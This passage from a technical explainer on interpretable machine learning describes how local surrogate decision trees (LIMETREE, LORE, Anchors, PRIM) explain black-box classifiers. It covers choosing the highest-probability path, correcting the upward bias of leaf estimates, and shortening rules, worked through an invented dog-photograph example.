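The first two sums run over the sampled feature vectors x′, and ω(x′) is the weight of each. The last sum runs over the classes c in C, the set of classes to explain. IR⁻¹(x′) is the altered input that corresponds to x′, f꜀ is the black box's probability for class c, and g꜀ is the value in the leaf that x′ reaches. The factor a is 1 for a single class and ½ for several, because the squared differences for one input can add up to 2 when the black box puts all its probability on one class and the tree puts all of its own on another. Multiplying by a and dividing by the total weight keeps the loss between 0 and 1, so ε has the same scale for every surrogate.

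For the Labrador column with equal weights, the loss and the penalties are:

| Depth | Leaves | Loss | Depth penalty | Width penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.102 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.059 | 0.333 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.009 | 0.667 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 8 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Minimising the sum would give a useless explanation here, a single leaf that predicts the average probability, because the sum is smallest at depth 0 with either penalty. With three features and the depth penalty, this would happen for any black box. The loss of a single leaf is the variance of the probabilities, which cannot exceed 0.25 for numbers between 0 and 1, but the first level of splits adds 0.333 to the penalty.

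The algorithm avoids this problem by looking for the shallowest tree with a loss of at most ε, rather than minimising the sum. In the example, an ε of 0.01 gives the tree with four leaves, and an ε of 0.005 gives the complete tree with eight. The choice of ε determines whether the coat appears in the rules.

### The limits of splitting one step at a time

The tree-learning method is greedy, meaning that it takes the best split at each node and never revisits it. *Surrogate Graph Partitioning for Spatial Prediction* (2025) notes that practical methods rely on such shortcuts because finding the best possible tree is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast as the problem grows. Exact algorithms now exist, helped by faster computers.

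Greedy splitting can miss features that matter only in combination. Suppose the probability of a class is 0.9 when exactly one of segments A and B is visible and 0.1 otherwise, and that showing a third segment, C, always adds 0.02. Splitting on A or B alone does not reduce the error, because the average is the same on both sides. The algorithm therefore splits on C first and needs three levels to isolate the pattern, whereas a tree that split on A and then B would capture almost all of the variation in two. When there are few features, an analyst can avoid this problem by trying every combination of splits. For eight segments, there are only 8 × 7 × 7 = 392 ways to choose the splits of a full tree of depth two.

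*Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026) tests greedy regression trees as local surrogates for a neural network on eight tabular data sets. It measures fidelity with R², the share of the variation in the black box's outputs that the surrogate reproduces. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. The invented Labrador tree scores 0.42 with one level of splits and 0.91 with two. A linear surrogate with all three features scores 0.74 and gives a probability of −0.18 when only the ball is visible.

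| Data set | Linear | Greedy tree | Neural tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 0.527 | 0.686 | 0.785 |
| Iris | 0.554 | 0.777 | 0.860 |
| Wine | 0.321 | 0.395 | 0.518 |
| Digits | 0.243 | 0.440 | 0.577 |
| Covertype | 0.362 | 0.556 | 0.632 |
| California Housing | 0.297 | 0.890 | 0.960 |
| Diabetes | 0.886 | 0.562 | 0.920 |
| Ames Housing | 0.865 | 0.506 | 0.713 |

The greedy trees beat the linear surrogates on six data sets, although the difference on Wine is small compared with its spread. They did much worse on Diabetes and Ames Housing. The high linear scores there suggest that the network's output changes at a nearly constant rate around each input, which a tree can only approximate with a series of steps. A tree therefore does not necessarily fit better than a linear model on tabular data. This problem does not arise for images whose segments are either visible or hidden, because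 a feature with only two values has no slope to approximate.

The neural trees in the last column start as greedy trees. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos then replace each sharp threshold with a gradual transition and adjust all the splits together. The resulting trees fit better than the greedy trees on every data set. They argue that a user can still trace a path from root to leaf and read off a rule. However, with gradual transitions an input belongs partly to several leaves, so the value at the end of one path is no longer the surrogate's output. A neural tree is therefore less suitable for explaining a probability with a single path rule.

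Squared error may also be the wrong quantity to minimise for some purposes. *ShapShift* (2026), a method for explaining shifts in a model's predictions, replaces the standard splitting criterion with one designed for that task. The new criterion left less of the shift unexplained at every tree size, by a moderate margin on the HELOC credit data and a very large one on Diabetes. Someone looking for the conditions that most favour Labrador also has a narrower goal than a low average error. In the invented four-leaf tree, the leaf with the highest probability matters most for this goal, yet it contains 0.065 of the remaining squared error of 0.070.

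### Trees fitted to predicted classes

Instead of probabilities, an analyst can give the tree only the class that the black box predicts for each input, known as a hard label. This is the only option if the black box returns no probabilities. van der Waa, Robeer and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive Explanations with Local Foil Trees*, do this to explain why a classifier chose one class instead of another, which they call the foil. They generate or select inputs, give more weight to those that resemble the original, and fit a classification tree that separates the foil from all other classes. On three small data sets and four types of classifier, the trees agreed well with the black boxes, with an average F1 score of 0.93. (F1 combines precision with the share of the foil's cases that the tree finds, and 1 is perfect.)

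This score measures agreement on the predicted class but not on its probability. In the first version of *LIMETREE*, Sokol and Flach compare a classifier that gives 49% to Labrador retriever and 48% to golden retriever with one that gives 98% to a single breed. Hard labels record only the top breed in each case, so the difference in confidence is lost.

The loss of information also affects where the tree stops growing. Classification trees commonly use Gini impurity to choose their splits, and *ShapShift* expresses it for surrogates as

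I(l) = Σ Σ [f(x) ≠ f(x′)]

where both sums run over the inputs in leaf l, and the bracket is 1 if the black box gives the two inputs different classes and 0 if it gives them the same class. In the three-segment example, suppose Labrador is the top class only for the two versions with probabilities of 0.60 and 0.96. Both end up in the leaf for a hidden ball and a visible face. Its impurity is 0, so the tree has no reason to split on the coat, even though showing the coat raises the probability by 0.36. The leaf reports Labrador in 100% of cases, and the other leaves report 0%, whether the black box's probability was 0.02 or 0.20.

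### One regression tree for each class

Shi, Zhang and Fan (2019), in *Explaining the Predictions of Any Image Classifier via Decision Trees*, keep the probabilities and fit a regression tree to one class at a time. They also use a weighted squared error as the loss, and they penalize the tree's depth. In one example, Google's Inception network gives a photograph a probability of 0.9935 for African chameleon. The tree has a leaf for pictures in which segments 28, 22 and 30 are all present. Its value, 0.991, is the average of the network's outputs for the sampled pictures in that leaf, so it need not match the probability for the intact photograph.

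Like Sokol and Flach, Shi and colleagues increase the depth until the tree is accurate enough, but they check the error only on the original image, so they may stop too early. In the invented example, the black box gives the original picture a probability of 0.08 for Labrador. After a single split on the ball, the tree predicts 0.05, an error of 0.03. If the limit were 0.05, the tree would stop there, with one leaf for all four versions without the ball. That leaf would predict 0.465 for each of them, although the black box's probabilities range from 0.10 to 0.96. Checking only the original may be enough for a rule that the original satisfies, but it doesn't test the leaf with the highest probability, which may describe a very different picture.

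For another photograph, Shi and colleagues fitted separate surrogates to three classes and compared their predictions for the intact image:

| Class | Black box | Linear surrogate | Regression tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table lamp | 0.4785 | 0.6264 | 0.4309 |
| Studio couch | 0.4203 | 0.6814 | 0.4682 |
| Pillow | 0.0227 | 0.0168 | 0.0191 |
| Total | 0.9215 | 1.3246 | 0.9182 |

The trees were closer to the black box than the linear surrogates were for all three classes, though this is a single image. The linear surrogates gave the lamp and the couch more than 60% each, which is impossible because the class probabilities must sum to 100%. The trees avoided that, but they ranked the couch above the lamp, reversing the black box's order. Each tree was within 0.05 of the black box, but the trees were fitted separately.

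Separate trees can also split on different features. In the invented example, fitting a tree of depth two to the golden retriever column gives a first split on the ball, as for Labrador, but then a split on the coat. The rules with the highest probabilities in the two trees are:

- IF ball hidden AND face visible THEN Labrador 0.78
- IF ball hidden AND coat visible THEN golden retriever 0.37

A picture with only the ball hidden satisfies both rules, and the two probabilities add up to 1.15. The black box gives this picture 0.96 for Labrador and 0.03 for golden retriever. The second rule is misleading because it averages two very different cases. With only the coat visible, the probability of golden retriever is 0.71, and adding the face reduces it to 0.03. The golden retriever tree does not split on the face, so someone comparing the two trees would not learn that the face separates the breeds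 once the ball is hidden.

A tree for one class also doesn't show which other class, if any, has a higher probability. If Labrador's probability is 0.40, it could be the highest, with the other 0.60 spread over hundreds of classes, or it could be well below that of a single other class.

### One tree for several classes

*LIMETREE* avoids these conflicts with a multi-output regression tree, whose leaves hold values for all the chosen classes. It is still a single tree, although Bouyahia and Kalogeratos list the method as an ensemble (a combination of many models) in their overview. The algorithm chooses each split by its effect on the squared error for all the classes together. In the example, the first split on the ball reduces the combined error for Labrador and golden retriever by 0.417, compared with 0.282 for the face and 0.096 for the coat. Both branches then split on the face:

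| Path | Labrador | Golden retriever | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball hidden, face visible | 0.780 | 0.025 | 0.805 |
| Ball hidden, face hidden | 0.150 | 0.365 | 0.515 |
| Ball visible, face visible | 0.070 | 0.005 | 0.075 |
| Ball visible, face hidden | 0.030 | 0.005 | 0.035 |

The contradiction has disappeared because every picture now reaches one leaf and gets both values from it. The table also shows that, in this example, when there is no ball, a visible face favours Labrador and a hidden face favours golden retriever.

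Sharing the splits makes the joint tree slightly less accurate for golden retriever, with a squared error of 0.238 compared with 0.231 for the separate tree. The difference could be larger for classes that depend on unrelated features. A joint tree may also have to be deeper. The loss for both classes at depth two is 0.019, so with an ε of 0.01 the algorithm would continue to the complete tree, whereas for Labrador alone it would stop at depth two.

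The totals in the table are below 1 because the tree covers only two of the classes, and the remaining probability belongs to classes the analyst left out, such as tennis ball. Sokol and Flach also warn that averaging could push the total above 1 and suggest rescaling the values if it does, but this cannot happen in a joint tree when the black box's probabilities add up to 1. For each input in a leaf, the probabilities of the chosen classes add up to at most 1. The leaf averages every class over the same inputs with the same weights, so the total of the averages is the average of those totals, which is also at most 1. The total can exceed 1 when the values come from separate trees, as with the 1.15 above, or when the black box scores each class independently.

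Rescaling the values to add up to 1 would be a mistake. In the leaf for a visible ball and a visible face, it would turn the 0.07 for Labrador into 0.93, although the black box never gives Labrador more than 0.08 when the ball is visible. A low total is useful because it indicates that classes outside the tree hold most of the probability. To find out which ones, the analyst has to add more classes to C and fit the tree again, which may change the splits and therefore the rules for Labrador.

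## Choosing the path with the highest probability

A fitted tree contains one rule per leaf, and the analyst has to decide which of them to report. To find the conditions that most favour a class c, the analyst compares the leaf values for that class and takes the largest:

t* = arg max v꜀(t), over all leaves t in T

T is the set of leaves, v꜀(t) is the value that leaf t stores for class c, and t* is the leaf in T with the highest v꜀(t). The highest-probability rule is the path rule for t*, which a program can find in one pass through the tree.

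In the four-leaf tree from the previous section, the probabilities for Labrador are 0.78, 0.15, 0.07 and 0.03, so the rule is "IF face visible AND ball hidden THEN Labrador 0.78". For golden retriever, the joint tree gives "IF face hidden AND ball hidden THEN golden retriever 0.365". This is the tree's best rule for golden retriever, but the probability is low, and the black box gives an average of 0.485 to classes outside the tree for the pictures in that leaf. A highest-probability rule shown without its probability could therefore make a reader wrongly think that the black box would predict that class.

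The selection compares leaf averages, so it can miss the input with the highest probability. If one leaf has two inputs with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, it averages 0.50, and the selection instead chooses a leaf whose two inputs are both at 0.60.

### A photograph with eight segments

*LIMETREE* applies this selection to the photograph of a dog with a tennis ball, for which the black box returns 99.28% for tennis ball and only 0.04% for Labrador retriever. Sokol and Flach divided the picture into eight segments, fitted a complete tree with 2⁸ = 256 leaves and took the path with the highest probability of Labrador:

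x₁ = 0 AND x₂ = 0 AND x₃ = 1 AND x₄ = 1 AND x₅ = 1 AND x₆ = 1 AND x₇ = 0 AND x₈ = 0

The rule keeps segments 3, 4, 5 and 6 and blacks out the other four. The black box gives the resulting image a 98% probability of being a Labrador, about 2,450 times the probability it gives the original.

Segment 8 shows the ball, and segment 3 shows the dog's face. Hiding only segment 8 makes the black box predict a golden retriever, so the change of breed comes from also hiding segments 1, 2 and 7. Linear surrogates fitted with LIME partly explain this. Segment 1 counted in favour of golden retriever, perhaps because it shows the long coat, and segment 2 counted against Labrador, possibly because it contains the ball's white stripe. The path alone doesn't show this, because all eight literals count equally in it.

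Sokol and Flach also used the same tree to find the pictures with the most segments hidden that the black box still classifies as a tennis ball. Three pictures tie, with only segments 7 and 8, 3 and 8, or 1 and 8 visible. With segments 7 and 8, the probability of tennis ball is 97%. Segment 8, the ball's segment, appears in all three pictures but is not enough by itself, because no picture with a single visible segment qualifies. It is not strictly necessary either. The black box still predicts a tennis ball when only segments 1 and 8 are hidden, perhaps because the neighbouring segments contain parts of the ball.

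Sokol and Flach describe these explanations as having a length of two, but each is a path with eight literals, two for the visible segments and six for the hidden ones. The 97% applies only to the picture in which segments 7 and 8 are visible and the other six are hidden. It does not establish that the black box would predict a tennis ball for every version with segments 7 and 8 visible, which is 64 of the 256.

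The results also depend on how the image is divided into segments. The preprint of *LIMETREE* has a similar example with eight segments, which a person adjusted by merging smaller ones. The best Labrador rule again keeps four segments and reaches a probability of 99%, but only two pictures tie for the shortest tennis-ball explanation, with probabilities of 90% and 66%.

### Factual and counterfactual rules

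The original photograph does not satisfy the Labrador rule, because all eight segments are visible in it. The rule describes a picture that would make the black box confident in Labrador, but it does not explain why the black box gave the original 0.04% for Labrador or 99.28% for tennis ball.

Two other kinds of rule start from the input itself. Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018), in *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*, define both for LORE, a method that fits a classification tree to inputs around the one being explained. For an input x, LORE returns a pair

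e = ⟨r, Φ⟩

where r is the factual rule, the path that x follows through the tree. Φ is a set of counterfactual rules, which are paths that lead to a different class. LORE counts the conditions on each such path that x fails, written nf(q, x) for a path q, and keeps the paths with the smallest count.

In LORE's worked example, the black box rejects a loan application from a 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800. The factual rule is "IF age ≤ 25 AND job = clerk AND income ≤ 900 THEN deny". Four paths in the tree lead to a granted loan. The tree stores only classes, so the probabilities in the last column are invented.

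| Path to a granted loan | Conditions the clerk fails | Probability of approval |
|---|---|---|
| age ≤ 25, clerk, income > 900 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 17 < age ≤ 25, other job | 1 | 0.55 |
| age > 25, other job, income ≤ 1,500 | 2 | 0.70 |
| age > 25, income > 1,500 | 2 | 0.95 |

LORE returns the first two paths as counterfactual rules. (The final line of the example labels them "deny" by mistake.) LORE also constructs a counterfactual input by changing x as little as possible, for instance by raising the clerk's income to just above 900. The highest-probability rule is the last path, which requires the clerk to be older and to earn almost twice as much. That rule describes the applicants the black box approves with the highest confidence, but it is poor advice for someone only 100 short of the nearest threshold.

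Even the smallest change may be impossible to make, such as when a rule requires someone to be younger. The documentation of KDD Lab's current software, *lore_sa.surrogate.DecisionTreeSurrogate*, lists separate functions for the factual and counterfactual rules, with an option to exclude features that cannot change. But these features may be the most informative ones for an auditor. In an example from COMPAS, a data set of risk scores for criminal defendants, one of LORE's counterfactuals lowers a "high risk" rating by changing only the defendant's race.

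The intact version of the invented dog photograph satisfies the factual rule "IF face visible AND ball visible THEN Labrador 0.07". The highest-probability rule for Labrador differs from it in one literal. It is also the counterfactual rule, because no other leaf has Labrador as its top class, but these two rules can differ. In *LIMETREE*'s photograph, the smallest change that produces golden retriever is to hide the ball. If the ball has to stay visible, the smallest change is to hide segments 2, 3 and 7, which covers the dog's face and gives golden retriever a probability of only 54%.

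LORE generates samples suited to counterfactual rules. A genetic algorithm starts from copies of x, mixes and mutates their values over ten generations, and favours inputs close to x. It runs once for inputs with the same class as x and once for inputs with the other class, so that the tree is trained on about equal numbers of both. Guidotti and colleagues compared the resulting rules with those from a single global tree, using the F1 score for agreement with the black box on the inputs a rule covers. The local rules scored 0.937 on COMPAS and 0.920 on German credit data, compared with 0.857 and 0.824 for the global ones. The local trees were also shallower, with average depths of 4.7 and 5.0 instead of 12 and 6.

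LORE's samples are less suitable for finding the highest probability because most of them lie near the boundary between the classes, where the black box's confidence is often low. If its confidence is highest for inputs far from x, LORE may never query them, and a regression tree fitted to these samples would have no leaf for that region.

### Searching a complete tree

A complete tree reproduces the black box's output for every version of the picture, so choosing the best leaf amounts to finding

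max f꜀(IR⁻¹(x′)), over all 2ᵈ vectors x′

For the photograph with eight segments, the analyst has to make all 256 queries before fitting the complete tree. Sorting the results by the probability of Labrador would find the same picture, with the same 98%, without a tree. The tree's path only lists the settings of the eight segments. The tree may still be worth fitting for other purposes, such as measuring each segment's importance across several classes.

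An incomplete tree can group versions under a shorter condition, which sorting cannot do. In the three-segment example, the best rule from the four-leaf tree leaves out the coat, but its value is an average of 0.78 instead of the 0.96 for a single picture. A path rule is useful as a generalisation only if the tree groups some of the versions.

### Why the highest estimate tends to be too high

When the analyst samples the inputs instead of listing them all, the leaf values are estimates. If a leaf contains n independent samples with equal weights, and the black box's outputs in that leaf have a standard deviation of s, the typical error of the leaf's average is s/√n. With a standard deviation of 0.25 and 25 samples, the typical error is 0.05.

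An error of that size may be acceptable for one leaf, but picking the largest of many estimates favours leaves whose errors happen to be positive. Suppose a tree has 32 leaves, the black box's true average is 0.70 in every one, and the errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05. The largest of 32 such errors is expected to be about 2.07 standard deviations above zero, so the expected value of the winning leaf is

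0.70 + 2.07 × 0.05 ≈ 0.80

The analyst would report a rule with a probability of about 0.80, even though its conditions make no difference. The chance that at least one leaf exceeds 0.75 is over 99%.

A real tree can do worse than this calculation suggests. The fitting procedure used the same samples to choose splits that separate the leaf averages, so some of the differences between leaves may come from noise. Leaves also vary in size. With the same spread of outputs, the average of a four-sample leaf has a typical error of 0.125, so small leaves are especially likely to have the highest average by chance.

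The simplest remedy is to query the black box again. The analyst keeps the literals of the chosen rule fixed, draws new values for everything else and averages the new outputs, with the same weights as before if the tree used any. This average has no upward bias because the new outputs weren't used to choose the rule. In the example with 32 equal leaves, it would be 0.70 on average. The analyst can sometimes remove the error entirely by querying every version that satisfies the rule. In a picture with eight segments, a path with three literals leaves five segments free, so there are only 2⁵ = 32 versions. New queries don't correct the choice of leaf, so it makes sense to test the best few candidates. If the analyst then picks the highest of the new averages, that number is again biased upward, though by less, and correcting it takes another set of queries.

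A minimum leaf size reduces the problem before a path is selected. The 32 leaves in the example have 25 samples each, or 800 in total. Requiring at least 100 samples per leaf would allow no more than eight leaves and halve the typical error to 0.025. The expected value of the highest leaf average would fall to about 0.74. However, a real high-probability region with fewer than 100 samples would end up in a larger leaf with a lower average.

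The analyst can also rank leaves by a lower confidence bound instead of the estimate:

v − z × s/√n

where z is 1.645 for a one-sided 95% bound on a single leaf. Take one leaf with a value of 0.85 from 16 samples and another with 0.80 from 144, both with a standard deviation of 0.24. Their bounds are 0.75 and 0.77, so the larger leaf wins despite its lower average. However, a bound for a single leaf is too generous when the analyst picks the best of many. With 32 equal leaves, the winner's bound would be about 0.72 on average, still above the true 0.70. A cautious correction divides the 5% error rate by the 32 leaves, which raises z to about 2.95 and lowers the winner's average bound to 0.66.

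### Anchors

Fitting a tree is not the only way to find a conjunction. The Anchors algorithm adds conditions to a rule directly and makes new queries as it goes. Ribeiro and colleagues define an anchor as a rule that the input x satisfies and that nearly always preserves the black box's prediction when the rest of the input changes. They measure the precision of a rule A, written prec(A), over altered versions of x that satisfy the rule. Among all the rules that meet the condition

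P(prec(A) ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − δ

the algorithm looks for the one with the greatest coverage. Ribeiro and colleagues set τ to 0.95 and δ to 0.05. In their example, the words "not" and "bad" form an anchor for a positive film review, because the black box predicts "positive" for nearly all similar sentences that contain both.

Anchors starts from an empty rule, which every input satisfies, and adds one condition per round. There are too many possible rules to test them all, as *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023), an analysis of Anchors for text, points out, and the precision of each can only be estimated. Anchors uses an algorithm called KL-LUCB to choose which candidates to sample. The algorithm keeps a lower and an upper bound on each candidate's precision, and repeatedly samples two candidates: the one with the best estimate and, among the others, the one with the highest upper bound. It stops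 when the second candidate's upper bound is no more than 0.1 above the first's lower bound. Before accepting a rule, Anchors keeps sampling until the rule's lower bound is above 0.95 or its upper bound is below 0.95. The final version of the search carries ten candidates from round to round, so one bad choice does not ruin the result.

This procedure is far less prone to overestimation than taking the largest value from a fitted tree. Ribeiro and colleagues tested it with three classifiers on each of three tabular data sets (income, reoffending and loans). On rows not used in the search, average precision ranged from 93.4% to 99.7% and reached the required 95% in seven of the nine cases. Average coverage ranged from 1.1% to 28.6%.

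An anchor serves a different purpose from the Labrador rule, though. It has to cover the input x being explained, which makes it a kind of factual rule, and its precision depends only on the predicted class, not on the probability. To find what would make the black box most confident, the search would have to allow rules that x does not satisfy and score them by average probability.

Requiring a rule to cover x can make the rule long when the black box is unsure. In one example, the black box gives a man a probability of 0.57 of earning more than $50,000. Almost any change to his data reverses the prediction, so his anchor needs conditions on nine of the 12 features. A highest-probability rule for the same class could be much shorter, because it does not have to cover him.

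For images, Anchors keeps the segments named in the rule and replaces the rest with parts of another photograph. Some of the resulting pictures are bizarre, such as those in which a beagle had no legs or was under water, yet the Inception v3 network gave "beagle" a probability above 90% for them. *GANchors* (2019) argues that such images do not represent those the classifier was trained for, and uses generative models to produce more realistic ones. A rule's precision and coverage may change with the choice of altered images, even though the black box stays the same.

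*MAnchors* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2025), another successor to Anchors, aims to shorten its running time. Yu and colleagues report that Anchors can take several hours to explain one input in certain settings, whereas the original experiments took seconds to minutes. Their method stores unfinished rules, which have high coverage but low precision, from earlier explanations. When a similar input arrives, the method replaces the features in a stored rule with the closest ones in the new input, for example "best" with "nice" in a positive sentence. It then adds conditions until the rule is precise enough. On the language model Llama 3 8B, this was 8.74 times as fast as Anchors and needed 87% fewer samples. Because the search starts from borrowed conditions, it may miss a better rule that lacks them. The method reduces this risk by discarding borrowed conditions that contribute little.

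### PRIM

The patient rule induction method (PRIM) is closer to selecting the path with the highest probability, because it searches directly for regions with a high average outcome. Friedman and Fisher (1999) introduced it as a general method for data analysis in *Bump hunting in high-dimensional data*. Ott and Hapfelmeier (2017), who apply it to clinical data, describe the regions as boxes that exceed a minimum size and a minimum average outcome. PRIM starts with a box around all the data and repeatedly removes a small fraction from one side to raise the average in the rest, a step called peeling. A reverse step, called pasting, can put small fractions back. Each box corresponds to a conjunction of ranges, such as "income between 40,000 and 60,000 AND age above 30". To apply PRIM to a black box, the analyst would use the predicted probability as the outcome.

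PRIM is called patient because it takes small steps. With 10,000 samples, a tree that halves the data at each split has only about 78 left after seven splits. If PRIM removes 5% of the remaining samples at a time, it takes about 90 steps to get below 100, so a poor early cut does less damage. It can also trim a column from both ends, which suits a probability that peaks in the middle of a range. *Package {prim}* (Duong, 2026), the manual for a current software version, describes the result as a sequence of nested boxes. The analyst can compare a large box with a moderate average to a small one with a higher average. The averages of small boxes are biased upward, like those of small leaves, because PRIM selects the boxes for their high averages, so they also need checking with new queries.

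PRIM loses most of its advantage on images because a segment is either visible or hidden, so the smallest possible cut removes half of the versions in the box. If the analyst lists all the combinations and weights them equally, every split divides a node in half, and the split that most reduces the squared error also produces the half with the highest average. Without pasting, PRIM therefore adds the same literals as a greedy tree on the path that always follows the higher branch. In the three-segment example, both first require the ball to be hidden and then the face to be visible. The tree also explores the lower branches, where a later split may uncover a higher value that PRIM would have discarded at the first step.

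## Writing the path as a conjunction and shortening it

The analyst can write a chosen path as a rule in several equivalent ways. The analyst can also shorten the rule, but some ways of shortening it change its claim.

### Five forms of one rule

In the invented three-segment photograph, the four-leaf tree gives Labrador 0.78 when the face is visible and the ball is hidden. With x₂ for the face and x₃ for the ball, the rule as a logical formula is

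x₂ = 1 ∧ x₃ = 0 → Labrador 0.78

where ∧ means AND. The path never tests the coat, x₁, so the coat can be visible or hidden.

A second form is suited to calculation. Liu and Mazumder (2023), in *FIRE*, a method for selecting rules from large collections of trees, write each rule as a product of indicator functions and the leaf value. An indicator function 1[…] equals 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 if it does not:

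r(x) = 1[x₂ = 1] × 1[x₃ = 0] × 0.78

If either condition fails, the product is 0, which means that the rule does not apply, not that the probability of Labrador is zero. The tree's output is the sum of the products for all four leaves, because every picture satisfies the conditions of exactly one leaf.

The third form is a box, like those that PRIM searches for. The rule "age at most 30 AND income above 50,000" describes a rectangle, and a rule with more columns describes a hyperrectangle. The tree gives the same value everywhere inside the box. With three binary features, the inputs are the eight corners of a cube, and the Labrador rule covers two adjacent corners.

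The fourth form is a sentence, such as "If the face is visible and the ball is hidden, the surrogate tree gives Labrador an average probability of 78%." *SIRUS* (Bénard, Biau and colleagues, 2019) builds a short list of rules from many trees, and each rule also gives a probability for cases that don't meet its conditions. One of its rules for Titanic passengers gives women in first or second class a 95% chance of survival and everyone else 25%.

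For photographs, the fifth form is the picture itself with the hidden segments blacked out. *LIMETREE* recommends it for the rule with eight literals that gives Labrador 98%, because people without technical training find the formula unappealing. One picture can represent that rule completely because the path specifies whether each segment is visible or hidden. For a shorter path, the picture must also mark the segments that may be either, which *LIMETREE* colours blue in its drawing of a tree. Without the mark, a reader of the 0.78 rule would see the coat either visible or blacked out and mistake that for a condition of the rule.

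### The paths taken together

In a correctly built decision tree, every input satisfies exactly one path rule. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, point to published trees that are built incorrectly. Some contain paths whose conditions contradict each other, so no input can follow them, and others have no path for certain inputs.

If the leaves store classes, joining all the paths for one class by OR gives a full description of when the tree predicts it. Izza and colleagues use a textbook tree that predicts whether someone reads or skips an item in a discussion. It has four paths:

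- IF long THEN skips
- IF short AND new thread THEN reads
- IF short AND follow-up AND known author THEN reads
- IF short AND follow-up AND unknown author THEN skips

The full description of "reads" is therefore "(short AND new thread) OR (short AND follow-up AND known author)". An OR of conjunctions is called disjunctive normal form. When the leaves store probabilities, the analyst first has to choose a threshold and then join the paths that meet it, for example all those where Labrador has a probability of at least 0.5.

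Rules from other sources may overlap, in which case a single rule no longer gives the model's output. For example, SIRUS lists seven rules for the Titanic data and averages their outputs. A woman in first class who paid £50 and had no parents or children aboard satisfies the rule that gives a 95% chance of survival, but the average over all seven rules is 64%.

If the analyst reports several paths, choosing neighbouring ones keeps the list shorter because they share conditions. FIRE favours neighbouring paths when it selects rules. In one example, Liu and Mazumder selected 16 rules with and without this preference, and the trees containing the selected rules had 44% fewer tests when the preference was used.

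### Merging thresholds

A path through the tree may test the same column several times. If it requires age above 30, then above 40, then at most 60, the first condition is redundant, and the rule becomes "age above 40 and at most 60". For each column, the analyst keeps only the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit.

Izza and colleagues express this as an intersection of sets:

ρ(i, R) = ∩ Sₗ

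Here R is the path, i is the feature, and each Sₗ is the set of values that one test on the path allows. The intersection, ρ(i, R), contains the values that pass all the tests. The formula also works for categories. If one test allows categories 1 and 3, and another allows 2, 3 and 4, only category 3 remains. If the intersection is empty, no input can follow the path.

Merging does not change the claim, because the shorter rule covers exactly the same inputs. After merging, a rule has at most one range or set of values per column, so a path with 12 tests on a four-column table becomes a rule with at most four conditions. Merging does not shorten rules about segments or words, because these features are binary and a path has no reason to test the same one twice.

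### Absent features and "at least two of three"

Requiring a feature to be absent restricts a rule as much as requiring one to be present. Shortening *LIMETREE*'s rule for Labrador to "segments 3, 4, 5 and 6 visible" would make it cover 16 versions of the picture, including the original photograph of the dog with the ball, instead of one. The conditions that the other four segments are hidden are therefore essential to the rule, even though negative conditions may be harder to read.

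Trees grown with TREPAN can also contain m-of-n tests, which an input passes if it meets at least m of n conditions. Renard and colleagues give the example 2-of-{x₁, ¬x₂, x₃}, where ¬ means NOT, and write it as

(x₁ ∨ ¬x₂) ∧ (x₁ ∨ x₃) ∧ (¬x₂ ∨ x₃)

where ∨ means OR. If at least two of the three conditions hold, every pair contains at least one of them, so all three brackets are true. If only one holds, the pair made up of the other two makes its bracket false.

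This is a conjunction, but of brackets rather than literals. Rewriting it as ordinary rules takes three conjunctions joined by OR:

(x₁ ∧ ¬x₂) ∨ (x₁ ∧ x₃) ∨ (¬x₂ ∧ x₃)

Expanding a 3-of-5 test into plain conjunctions produces ten of them, and a path with two such tests on different features produces 100. These conjunctions also overlap, unlike the paths of a tree. It is usually better to keep the test as "at least three of these five".

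The branch for inputs that fail the test has a similar form. Failing a 2-of-3 test means at least two of the three conditions are false, and failing a 2-of-5 test means at least four of the five are false. In general, failing an m-of-n test means meeting at least n − m + 1 of the opposite conditions. Renard and colleagues warn that such negations are hard to grasp, but they also note that trees with simpler tests must be much larger to reach the same fidelity.

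### Redundant literals

Some literals are on a path only because the tree happened to test that feature first. Consider a tree with three leaves:

- IF x₁ = 1 THEN 0.95
- IF x₁ = 0 AND x₂ = 1 THEN 0.90
- IF x₁ = 0 AND x₂ = 0 THEN 0.10

The second rule includes x₁ = 0, but an input with x₂ = 1 gets 0.90 if x₁ is 0 and 0.95 if x₁ is 1, so x₂ = 1 alone guarantees at least 0.90. Dropping x₁ = 0 shortens the rule and increases the number of combinations it covers from one to two. It also changes the rule's conclusion from an exact value to a lower bound.

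The analyst could instead report an average for x₂ = 1, but the average, unlike the lower bound, depends on how often x₁ is 1. The average is 0.925 if x₁ is 1 in half of cases and 0.945 if x₁ is 1 in 90% of cases.

The redundant literal can also mislead. A reader of "x₁ = 0 AND x₂ = 1 THEN 0.90" may think that the absence of the first feature supports the class, when its presence would raise the probability to 0.95. The literal is there because the tree sends inputs with x₁ = 1 to a different leaf.

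### Sufficient reasons

A sufficient reason is a set of conditions that guarantees the tree's prediction whatever values the other features take. For an input v to which the tree gives class c, Izza and colleagues define a set of features X as sufficient if

for every input x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in X, then κ(x) = c

where κ(x) is the class the tree gives to x. They call such a set a weak abductive explanation, and drop the word "weak" if removing any feature would break the guarantee. Many other writers reserve the term "sufficient reason" for sets that cannot be reduced in this way.

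This definition fixes features to the values of one input, such as age = 45. Izza and colleagues also define a version for paths, which keeps the path's conditions, such as age above 40 and at most 60. That version suits highest-probability rules because the input being explained often does not satisfy those rules.

To shorten a path, the analyst first decides what the rule must guarantee, which may be a class or a minimum probability, and then tests each literal in turn:

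1. Remove one literal from the rule.
2. Find all the leaves that an input satisfying the remaining literals could reach. These are the leaves whose paths do not contradict any remaining literal.
3. If every one of these leaves meets the guarantee, leave the literal out. Otherwise, put it back.
4. Repeat with the next literal until each has had one test.

One round is enough because removing more literals can only add reachable leaves, so a literal found to be necessary stays necessary. The procedure is also fast, taking at most 2,560 comparisons between a rule and a leaf for a path with 10 literals in a tree with 256 leaves.

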